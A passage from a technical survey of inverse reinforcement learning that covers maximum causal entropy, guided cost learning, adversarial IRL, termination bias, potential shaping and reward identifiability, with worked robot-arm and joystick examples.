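5. Update the weights, and return to step 2 until the two sets of feature expectations agree closely enough.

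Each round has to cover every state and action. Heim's ships move in four directions on a grid of 100 × 100 positions, so every update of the weights already involves 40,000 state-action pairs.

For tasks without a fixed length, the policy no longer depends on the time step, and soft value iteration runs until the values converge. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ about 44 iterations reduce it a hundredfold. Discounting also keeps the sum over ever longer paths from growing without limit, as it can in the undiscounted path model.

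### Learning how much someone minds an accident

Suppose a person chooses between the safe route and the shortcut 100 times, takes the shortcut 10 times, and has an accident on five of those 10 trips. The only feature is whether an accident happens, rewards are not discounted, and the task is to find the feature's weight $w$. The soft action-value is 0 for the safe route and $0.5w$ for the shortcut.

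With $w = 0$, the model takes the shortcut half the time and has an accident on 25% of trips. The accident rate in the recordings is 5%, so gradient steps lower $w$ until it settles at −4.39, where the model takes the shortcut on 10% of trips, as the person did.

The path model can also match the 5% accident rate, but with a weight of only −1.85. With that weight, it predicts the shortcut on 37% of trips, and the accident rate fits only under the assumption that the person is unusually lucky. An observer using this model would underestimate how much the person minds accidents and would predict their choices badly.

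The fitted weight also predicts choices under new conditions. If the shortcut failed only one time in ten, its value would be −0.44, and the causal model predicts that the person would take it on 39% of trips.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

The algorithm also has a purely statistical justification. Assume that the person follows the soft policy for some unknown weights, and choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Discounting later actions as before, the average log-likelihood is

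$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t) \big)\right]$$

Substituting the soft Bellman equation for $Q_t$ makes almost everything cancel. The value of each later state appears once with a plus sign, as the continuation of one step, and once with a minus sign, at the start of the next. What remains is

$$L(w) = w \cdot \mu_E - V_0(s_0) = -g(w)$$

Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the dual function. Gleave and Toyer note two limits to this result. When $\gamma$ is below 1, $L$ is not a true log-likelihood, because it gives later actions less weight. The cancellation also requires the recorded outcomes to occur in the proportions that the transition probabilities imply, and a finite set of recordings only approximates those proportions.

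The second limit can matter with little data. If the same ten shortcuts had led to seven accidents instead of five, matching the accident rate would require the model to take the shortcut on 14% of trips, with a weight of −3.63. The person's choices are unchanged, so maximising the likelihood of the actions would still give 10% and −4.39. Feature matching would therefore overestimate the person's willingness to take risks because of bad luck. Ziebart and colleagues point to a remedy in their 2010 paper, which is to compute both sets of feature expectations with the same transition probabilities. Ten shortcuts would then count as five expected accidents, however many actually occurred.

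The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as the output of a neural network. The entropy argument does not apply to these rewards, but Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice.

If every action has a certain outcome, the same cancellation happens along each single path. Without discounting, the probability of a path becomes

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{e^{V_0(s_0)}}$$

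which is the path distribution of 2008 with $Z = e^{V_0(s_0)}$. A person driving on a road network or moving a very obedient robot arm can therefore be modelled either way.

### Is the problem convex?

Sources disagree about whether the original problem is convex, meaning that it has no local optima that could trap a search, because they are describing different variables. Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex and Heim repeats this, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general.

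The maximum causal entropy problem is not convex in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a task succeeds only if the person pushes right twice, and the policy must match their success rate of 25%. A policy that pushes right with probability 1 at the first step and 0.25 at the second satisfies this constraint, and so does one that uses 0.25 and then 1. If the problem were convex, the average of these two policies would also satisfy the constraint. But the average pushes right with probability 0.625 at both steps, which gives a success rate of 39%.

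Ziebart and colleagues make the constraints linear by using the probabilities of whole action sequences as variables, with each action depending only on the states up to that point. Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program instead uses the expected number of visits $x_{sa}$ to each state-action pair. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses these visit counts to turn a non-convex policy problem into a convex one. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), maximising causal entropy allows such a convex formulation, whereas maximising the entropy of paths is non-convex even in a fully observed decision process.

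The dual function is convex in the weights even without the convex reformulation, so gradient steps of suitable size approach its minimum. The reformulation guarantees that this minimum also solves the original problem, provided that some policy achieves the demonstrated feature counts and every action has a positive probability. If a person never took the shortcut in 100 trips, the second condition would fail and the weight on accidents would decrease without limit. Allowing a small mismatch in the feature counts keeps the weight finite.

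### Mistakes or hidden reasons?

Economists had nearly the same model more than two decades earlier. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rust's 1987 work on dynamic discrete choice, the study of repeated decisions among a few options. In this model the person makes no mistakes. Each action brings the reward $r(s,a)$ plus a private amount $\varepsilon(a)$ that only the person sees, and the person always picks the action with the highest total value. If the private amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choices look random to the observer and follow the soft Bellman equations exactly.

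When an assistive controller corrects an odd push of the joystick, it helps if the push was a slip but does harm if the operator had noticed a crack in the cup that the sensors missed. The push has the same probability under both readings, so the controller cannot use the model to determine which one is true.

The economic reading fits the equations better. If two actions in some state are worth 0 and −2, the soft policy takes the worse one 12% of the time. A person who made mistakes at this rate would average −0.24, but the soft value of the state is +0.13, higher than the value of its best action. This makes sense if the person's choices vary for good private reasons, but not if they vary because of clumsiness. A clumsy operator who keeps the arm well away from a glass, because they expect to fumble, is responding to a risk that the soft value leaves out. Inference with this model would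 attribute the detour to a dislike of being near the glass.

Rawat and Rust also criticise interpreting the entropy bonus literally, because it is unclear why people should care how random their own policy is. This objection applies to the psychological interpretation and doesn't affect the estimation method.

The algorithm above solves the soft Bellman equations again after every change in the weights. A method from economics, which Hotz and Miller published in 1993, avoids this repetition. It first estimates from the recordings how often people take each action in each state. It uses these frequencies, with a correction for the private amounts, to compute the long-run feature totals that follow each action, and then fits the weights. Errors in the frequencies carry over into the weights. A few recordings of one operator would leave most states with no frequencies, so the method suits large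 datasets better.

### The experiments of 2010

When Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced maximum causal entropy, they extended the worst-case prediction guarantee for paths to a forecaster who knows the transition probabilities and has to predict each action before seeing its outcome. A controller estimating an operator's goal is in the same position.

They tested it on three simulated problems. The first was hovering a helicopter in a simulator with random disturbances. The training data were five 100-step flights, produced by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. The cost was an unknown quadratic function, so the method had to match averages of squares and products of the helicopter's state variables.

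Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the causal entropy model's cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. This is because, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus random noise, and removing the noise can only lower a quadratic cost. In this special case, the method recovers from imperfect attempts what the demonstrator was trying to do.

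The second test was a game of pursuit and evasion between three agents on a 4 × 4 grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent had a preference, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (liking), for sharing a cell with each of the others. The researchers generated behaviour from policies that were optimal for randomly chosen planning horizons. In each of six settings, they trained on five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. In some settings, an evader even helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target to be spared itself.

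The causal model consistently predicted actions better than a model that averaged over future states, as the extended path model does. The second model can assume lucky outcomes, so the test was hard for it because moves often failed. To learn one agent's preferences, the method treated the other agents' policies as part of the transition probabilities. Since none of the policies was known at the start, it cycled through the agents, which is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. A robot's assistance could be modeled in the same way, as part of the world that an operator responds to, provided the operator knows how the robot will behave.

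In the third test, a mechanic had to repair a car that would not start. The mechanic could test or replace parts, and saw only the results of these actions, not the underlying faults. Every action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration, so the weights would show whether the mechanic was honest, greedy or in a hurry. The simulated mechanic added random noise to the value of each action and chose the action with the highest total. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model beat a model that predicted actions from their past frequencies, and its error rate quickly reached the limit set by the mechanic's randomness.

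In the second and third tests, the simulated agents did not follow the soft policy, so the method can evidently tolerate some mismatch. But the researchers knew the transition probabilities and the relevant features exactly, and no humans took part. Ziebart's thesis did use human data, including the Pittsburgh taxi records and several weeks of observations of people walking indoors.

### Games, crowds and tasks without an end

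Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, restated the method more generally as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interaction with a known one. When an operator controls a robot arm, the unknown process is the operator's policy and the known one is the arm's response to commands. They applied the principle to inverse optimal control and to computing equilibrium strategies in games played over several steps.

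The second application builds on *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011). In a correlated equilibrium, the players follow a joint plan, as drivers do at traffic lights, and none gains by deviating from it. A game can have many such plans. Choosing the one with the highest causal entropy gives a unique prediction with the smallest worst-case log loss. In games of fixed length, a procedure similar to value iteration can find this plan.

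Recent extensions cover mean-field games, which have so many agents that each responds only to the overall distribution of the others. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) replaces the weighted sum of listed features with a much more flexible class of reward functions, but keeps discounted causal entropy as the objective.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, removed the discount factor. The agents' objective is the average reward per step over an endless task, so the next minute counts no more than a minute next year. Soft value iteration is then no longer guaranteed to converge, because there is no discount factor to shrink the errors at each iteration.

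Their solution uses randomness in the environment as a substitute for discounting. Suppose that, whatever the state and action, there is at least a 10% chance that the next state comes from one common distribution. Subtracting this shared part leaves transition weights that sum to 0.9, which shrink errors just as a discount factor of 0.9 would. The resulting algorithms have convergence guarantees, and they closely recovered the demonstrated policies in simulations of malware spread and consumer choice.

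The theory assumes that long-run behaviour settles into the same pattern wherever it starts. This suits a continuing task, such as driving a wheelchair around a house all day, but not one in which the arm can drop and break the cup, because the operator cannot undo the damage.

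## Learning rewards in continuous or unknown environments

Maximum causal entropy needs a soft value for every state, and a robot arm has far too many states for that. Seven joints, each with an angle and a velocity, make a state of 14 numbers. Dividing each number into only ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. Without such a grid, the partition function becomes an integral over every path the person could have taken:

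$$Z = \int e^{R(\tau)}\, d\tau$$

The transition probabilities may also be unknown, since nobody has an exact model of a peg scraping the edge of a hole.

Between 2011 and 2018, researchers found ways to approximate $Z$ near the demonstrations, to estimate it from samples, and to train a classifier instead. Robotics has since shifted towards end-to-end systems. Gammelli and colleagues describe how some of these learn to map sensor readings directly to actions. This is a modern form of copying, and it produces no reward that a controller could reuse.

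### Approximating the reward around a demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, assume that a demonstrated path lies near a peak of the total reward, and they look only at the shape of that peak. Outcomes are certain in their setting, so the sequence of actions $u$ determines the path and its total reward $r(u)$. For a slightly different sequence $\tilde u$, they approximate the reward to second order:

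$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u - u)^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2} (\tilde u - u)^{\top} H (\tilde u - u)$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the total reward at the demonstration, and the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, is its curvature. The exponential of this expression is a bell curve, whose integral has a simple formula. Replacing an integral in this way is called Laplace's method, and it gives

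$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2} \log 2\pi$$

where $d$ is the number of action values in the path. At a peak $H$ is negative, so the first term penalises any reward that a small change in the actions would have increased. The second term favours steep peaks.

Suppose a person pushes a joystick once in each of three recordings, with sizes 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the reward for a push of size $u$ is $-\frac{k}{2}(u-m)^2$. The formula is then the log density of a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $1/k$, and the best fit is $m = 1.0$ and $k = 37.5$. If the pushes had been twice as far from their mean, $k$ would be a quarter as large.

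The local method only requires demonstrations to be better than small variations of themselves. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. The path model has to account for the shorter route not being taken, so it may infer that the driver dislikes something along it. The local method avoids this error because it doesn't compare the two routes, but for the same reason it cannot learn from the choice of route when the person did choose the best one overall.

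In a simulated navigation task, the path model failed to recover the right behaviour from locally optimal examples, no matter how many it was given, while the local method succeeded. On a simulated arm, the path model's grid became unmanageable beyond two links, but the local method handled eight links, or 16 state dimensions, with little loss of quality. The method still needs a known model of the dynamics and features that change smoothly, so it is poorly suited to a feature that jumps when the gripper touches the table.

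### From soft values to shortest paths

Laplace's method also makes prediction faster. Javdani and colleagues follow a 2013 derivation by Dragan and Srinivasa, which applies the approximation around the best path to a goal instead of around a demonstration. Let $V_g(x)$ be the lowest cost of reaching goal $g$ from state $x$, and let $H$ now be the Hessian of the cost along the best path. The soft version of this cost is approximately

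$$V_g^{\text{soft}}(x) \approx V_g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

If the Hessian is the same everywhere, the correction is a constant. The soft action-values differ from the ordinary ones by a constant too, which leaves

$$\pi(u \mid x, g) \propto e^{V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)}$$

The difference $Q_g - V_g$ is the extra cost of starting with push $u$ instead of the best push. If the best path to the cup costs 3.0 and the best path that starts with this push costs 3.5, the push gets a score of $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. These scores do not sum to 1, but if the missing normalizing factor is the same for every goal, it cancels when the controller compares goals.

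Shortest-path costs sometimes have an exact formula, as with the distance-based cost that Javdani and colleagues wrote by hand. This formula let their system update its inference and the arm's motion 50 times a second. The constant-Hessian approximation is exact for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but their cost is not quadratic. The approximation is also inaccurate around obstacles. If two equally good paths lead round a jug, the soft value includes both while the shortest-path value includes only one. This creates a difference of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ that may apply to one goal and not another.

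### Nonlinear rewards

An operator may mind a tilted cup only when it is full. A weighted sum of "tilted" and "full" cannot express this, because each feature alone would need a weight of zero. A designer can add a feature for the combination, but must first anticipate that it matters.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) lets the reward be any fairly smooth function of the features. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over such functions that assigns similar rewards to states with similar features. The method also learns how relevant each feature is, so two states that differ only in irrelevant features get nearly the same reward.

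They tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was negative within three cells of one colour, but positive if the agent was also within two cells of a second colour. From 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that performed as well as the true one and also worked on new grids. Methods with linear rewards did worse on both the original and new grids.

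Levine and Koltun combined this kind of reward with their local approximation to learn driving styles from sixteen 13-second human examples. The simulated car had continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. With the reward learned from an aggressive driver, the car averaged 158.1 km/h, and the human averaged 158.2. It matched the human less closely in the tailgating style, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the human's 115.3.

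### Guided cost learning

Sampling can handle unknown dynamics, because a robot can try out paths without a model of what will happen. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function from $M$ paths drawn from some distribution $q$:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for the fact that the sampler produces some paths more often than others. The same importance weights give the gradient for a reward with parameters $\theta$ and $N$ demonstrations:

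$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta R(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla_\theta R(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a weighted sum of features, this is again the observed feature counts minus the expected ones.

The estimate is unreliable when the sampler rarely picks high-reward routes. For the earlier routes, with rewards of −1, −1 and −2, $Z$ is 0.871. If the sampler picks the long route 99.9% of the time and each short one 0.05% of the time, 100 samples will usually contain only the long route and give an estimate of 0.14. About one batch in ten will include a short route, whose weight of 736 pushes the estimate above 7. The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, but each one is far from it.

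The ideal sampler draws paths in proportion to $e^{R(\tau)}$, because every weight then equals $Z$. That sampler is the soft policy for the current reward, which takes a lot of computation to find and changes whenever the reward does. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward together. The robot tries a few paths, the algorithm updates the reward using all samples so far, and a few steps of reinforcement learning make the sampler more likely to draw paths that score highly under the new reward. The weights correct for the remaining difference between this sampler and the ideal one, so the algorithm never has to solve the forward problem completely. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the method still relies on the path model's assumption that outcomes are certain.

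Finn and colleagues used neural networks for the reward, with up to about 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks. Training can make such a flexible reward rise without limit on the demonstrations while the estimate of $Z$ stays low, because the samples used for the estimate look different from the demonstrations. They found that this happened often with small batches, and prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a path or failed to improve steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty suits tasks with steady progress towards a goal, such as reaching for a cup, better than repetitive ones, such as stirring.

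They tested the method on a real two-armed robot, a PR2, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the arm by hand. They compared it with an earlier method that used a fixed sampler.

| Task | Fixed sampler | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy for the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
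| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

On Finn and colleagues' pouring task, a linear reward never succeeded. They concluded that for complex skills, the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They could still pour almonds by keeping the policy and discarding the reward, but a shared autonomy controller needs a reward that it can reuse.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

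A classifier can take the place of the estimate of $Z$. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces imitations while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a policy $\pi$ as the generator and give the discriminator a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

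$D$ is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The policy's own probabilities are known, so only $f$ has to be learned. The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator on expert and policy actions and improving the policy with the reward

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy's reward is $f$ plus the usual bonus for unpredictability. Suppose the expert pushes right 80% of the time in some state, the policy does so 50% of the time, and both visit the state equally often. The best discriminator has $e^f = 0.8$ for a push right and $0.2$ for a push left. The policy's reward is then $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for pushing right and $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for pushing left, so it learns to push right more often.

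Training settles when the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. At that point

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $Q$ and $V$ are its soft values. This difference is called the advantage. It is enough to predict an operator in the setting of the demonstrations, because $e^f$ is the probability of each action. But as a reward it carries over to a changed setting no better than a copied policy does.

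Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a term for the change in value:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

If the true reward also depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals that reward and $h$ equals the soft value, each up to a constant. The proof requires that each action in a given state have only one possible next state, because the advantage contains the average value over possible next states, while $h(s')$ is the value of the one that actually followed. In the earlier shortcut example, the expert's probability of taking the shortcut is the same whether it then succeeds or fails, so the best $f$ must be the same in both cases. But $h$ would have to differ greatly between the two resulting states, which are worth 1 and −100.

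The proof also requires the states to be linked through shared predecessors. Gleave and Toyer show that a grid where every action moves to a neighbouring cell fails this condition, and that adding a "stay" action fixes it. A joystick that the operator can release provides such an action. Gleave and Toyer also caution that the theory describes the optimum but does not prove that training reaches it.

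Fu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward transfers to a changed robot, using a simulated four-legged one. They learned the reward from the intact robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 315 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot by generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that recovers no reward, scored −59.

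A reward restricted to states cannot penalize large or jerky commands. On a simulated running robot whose body did not change, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. All the demonstrators in these tests were trained policies, not people.

### Termination bias

A policy can score well even when the learned reward is poor. Many simulated tasks end early when the robot falls or reaches its goal, and the software usually counts every reward after that as zero. A learned reward that is always positive therefore favors prolonging the task, while one that is always negative favors ending it quickly. The formula for the reward can cause this termination bias whatever the demonstrations contain, because $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative and $\log D$ is never positive.

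In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on a simulated one-legged hopper, whose task ends when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the policy received the same positive reward at every step. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed direct copying of the expert's actions.

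Reaching tasks have the opposite problem. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, and the discriminator gives these steps probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3. With the positive formula and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's path has a total discounted reward of 1.78. If the agent returns to the start after the first step and then takes both steps, the total rises to 2.44, even if the backward step has no reward. A simulated arm trained with this formula completely failed to learn to reach a block, despite 600 human demonstrations.

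Fu and colleagues' reward can be positive or negative, but it is biased toward negative values early in training, when the discriminator easily identifies the policy's actions. Policies therefore often learn to end the task early. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by treating the time after the task ends as a state with its own learned reward, and the arm then quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The fix can slow learning. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), a version of it needed more samples than the uncorrected method. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length, where a policy cannot gain anything by ending early or prolonging the task.

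## Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart

Some uncertainty about a person's reward remains however much data a researcher collects. Suppose an operator follows the soft policy exactly and a researcher records them indefinitely. The share of times the operator takes each action in each state converges to the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the researcher can learn the transition probabilities from the same recordings. Under exact optimality, indifference to everything could explain any behaviour. Under the soft policy, an indifferent person would choose every action equally often, so indifference cannot explain the behaviour of an operator who favours some actions. But infinitely many rewards still predict exactly the recorded behaviour.

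### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known family of such rewards in 1999, while studying how to speed up reinforcement learning with extra rewards for promising steps. These extra rewards can backfire. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer-playing agent that gets a reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. As Gleave and Toyer recount, Ng and his co-authors proved that an extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has the form

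$$F(s, s') = \gamma \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The potential $\phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it is zero where the task ends. Adding $F$ to a reward is called potential shaping.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path of $n$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^n \phi(s_n) - \phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term $\gamma^n \phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Every path from $s_0$ therefore changes in value by the same amount, $-\phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Gleave and Toyer extend the result to soft policies. Shaping lowers a state's soft value and each of its soft action-values by $\phi(s)$, and the policy depends only on the difference between them, so it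 does not change.

In the earlier line of cells, the cup was three cells to the right, the push that reached it earned a reward of 10, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9. Let the potential of each cell be its optimal value, and let the task end at the cup.

| Push | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from 3 cells away to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Right, from 2 cells away to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
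| Right, from 1 cell away to the cup | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Left, from 3 cells away to 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54 |

Under the shaped reward, reaching the cup earns nothing, and all that matters is not pushing the wrong way. A first push to the left is still worth 1.54 less than a push to the right. Someone who wants the cup would steer exactly like someone who only dislikes moving away from it.

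### Every reward that explains a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the rewards that explain a given soft policy. Their reward $f(s,a)$ depends on the state and action, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability, which the earlier formulas set to 1. If $\pi$ gives every action a positive probability, the rewards that produce it are exactly those of the form

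$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ is any function of the state.

One direction is a rearrangement. A soft policy satisfies $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted future value gives the formula with $v = V$. For the other direction, choose any $v$ and compute the action-values for the resulting reward, using $v$ as the value of the next state. Each action-value is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The soft maximum over actions is then

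$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s)$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and the soft policy is $\pi$.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so one degree of freedom per state remains. On a grid of 25 cells with four directions, knowing the policy perfectly gives 75 independent numbers for 100 unknown rewards.

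An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can reproduce a policy without recovering the reward behind it. In the supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues gave an algorithm the exact policy for a randomly generated Markov decision process with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

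A researcher can still choose one reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule and proves how accurately a finite set of recordings can recover the chosen reward. The rule gives the estimate a well-defined target, but it is not evidence that the person has this reward rather than another that explains the same behaviour.

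### Seeing the same person in different conditions

An action-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Observing one policy is not enough to separate the two, but observing how the policy changes under different conditions can be. In the earlier example, the person is either at the cup or away from it, and from either state one push leads to the cup and the other leads away. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, three different rewards all give a 71% probability that the person will choose the cup.

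| Reward | Original conditions | Push to the cup works half the time | Discount factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step spent at the cup | 71% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.9 whenever a push ends at the cup | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| 0.9 for pushing towards the cup, whatever happens | 71% | 71% | 71% |

If the joystick becomes unreliable, someone who wants the cup has a reason to change their behaviour, but someone who enjoys pushing it for its own sake does not. Reducing the discount factor makes future time at the cup less valuable but does not affect the other two rewards, which arrive immediately.

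Cao and colleagues proved that two sets of observations are enough to recover $f(s,a)$ up to a constant, provided that the discount factors or transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Each set of observations gives its own version of the formula, with its own value function. Setting the two versions equal gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. The conditions differ sufficiently if

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

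can hold only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. In the 10-state experiment, adding the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

The theorem assumes that $f(s,a)$ stays the same when the conditions change. This excludes the reward for a push that ends at the cup, because its average per push halves when the joystick fails half the time. That reward differs from the reward for time at the cup only by potential shaping, so no change in transition probabilities can distinguish the two. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same.

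When the conditions differ only slightly, the data must be very accurate. In the two-state example, the true value of a step at the cup is 1. If the measured log-odds of the person choosing the cup are off by 0.05, the estimate of that value changes by 0.125 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but by 5 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89.

A researcher cannot set an operator's discount factor, so it is more practical to change the device, as Herlant and colleagues did when they added a one-second delay to each mode switch. The operator has to know about the change and plan for it, or their behaviour will not reflect the new conditions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies another option, which is to combine the behaviour of people who want the same thing but differ in patience or in the device they use.

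A known deadline can have a similar effect. The last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final outcome, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that a single deadline can be enough if the reward function does not change over time and the value of the final outcome is known. When each action has only one possible outcome, one sufficient condition is that the person can stay in the starting state and has at least one more step than they need to reach any other state.

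Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also removes most of the freedom, but some remains on the earlier grid without a "stay" action. If its cells are coloured like a chequerboard, every move changes the colour. Adding 0.9 to the reward of white cells and subtracting 1 from that of black cells therefore does not change behaviour when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because the gain on each white cell cancels the discounted loss on the black cell that follows. When outcomes are random, Cao and colleagues also require enough different actions to separate the possible next states. In their extreme case, a person has only one available action, so their behaviour gives no information about the reward.

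### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a machine that works for the same person on many tasks. The person has a lasting reward $\theta$, which might cover safety and courtesy, and each task adds a known reward $R$. The person acts optimally for $\theta + R$. In the paper's example, a self-driving car rewarded for parallel parking could succeed while boxing in its neighbours, which the person would mind. Two versions of $\theta$ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

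If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ by binary search. In each task the person either stays in a state, where the machine can add a bonus, or moves permanently to a reference state with a reward of zero. Suppose their lasting reward for having the hand near their face is −0.6, and the machine starts with a range of −1 to 1. With no bonus the person leaves, so the reward is at most 0. With a bonus of 0.5 they still leave, so it is at most −0.5. With a bonus of 0.75 they stay, so it is at least −0.75. Seven tasks are enough to find the reward to within 0.01.

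The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because one task can give each state its own bonus. But each demonstration has to show what the person does from every state, and real kitchens don't have bonuses that an experimenter can adjust.

The more realistic case is one in which the machine has no control over the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for $\theta$ and acts as if the centre were correct. A demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the machine fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown weights, it makes at most

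$$2d(d+1) \log \frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. For three weights and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, this is about 100. The bound is a worst case, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than a number that grows with $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The machine may never identify $\theta$ in this setting. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for the machine to act well, and its remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ does no harm until the task changes.

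### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity?

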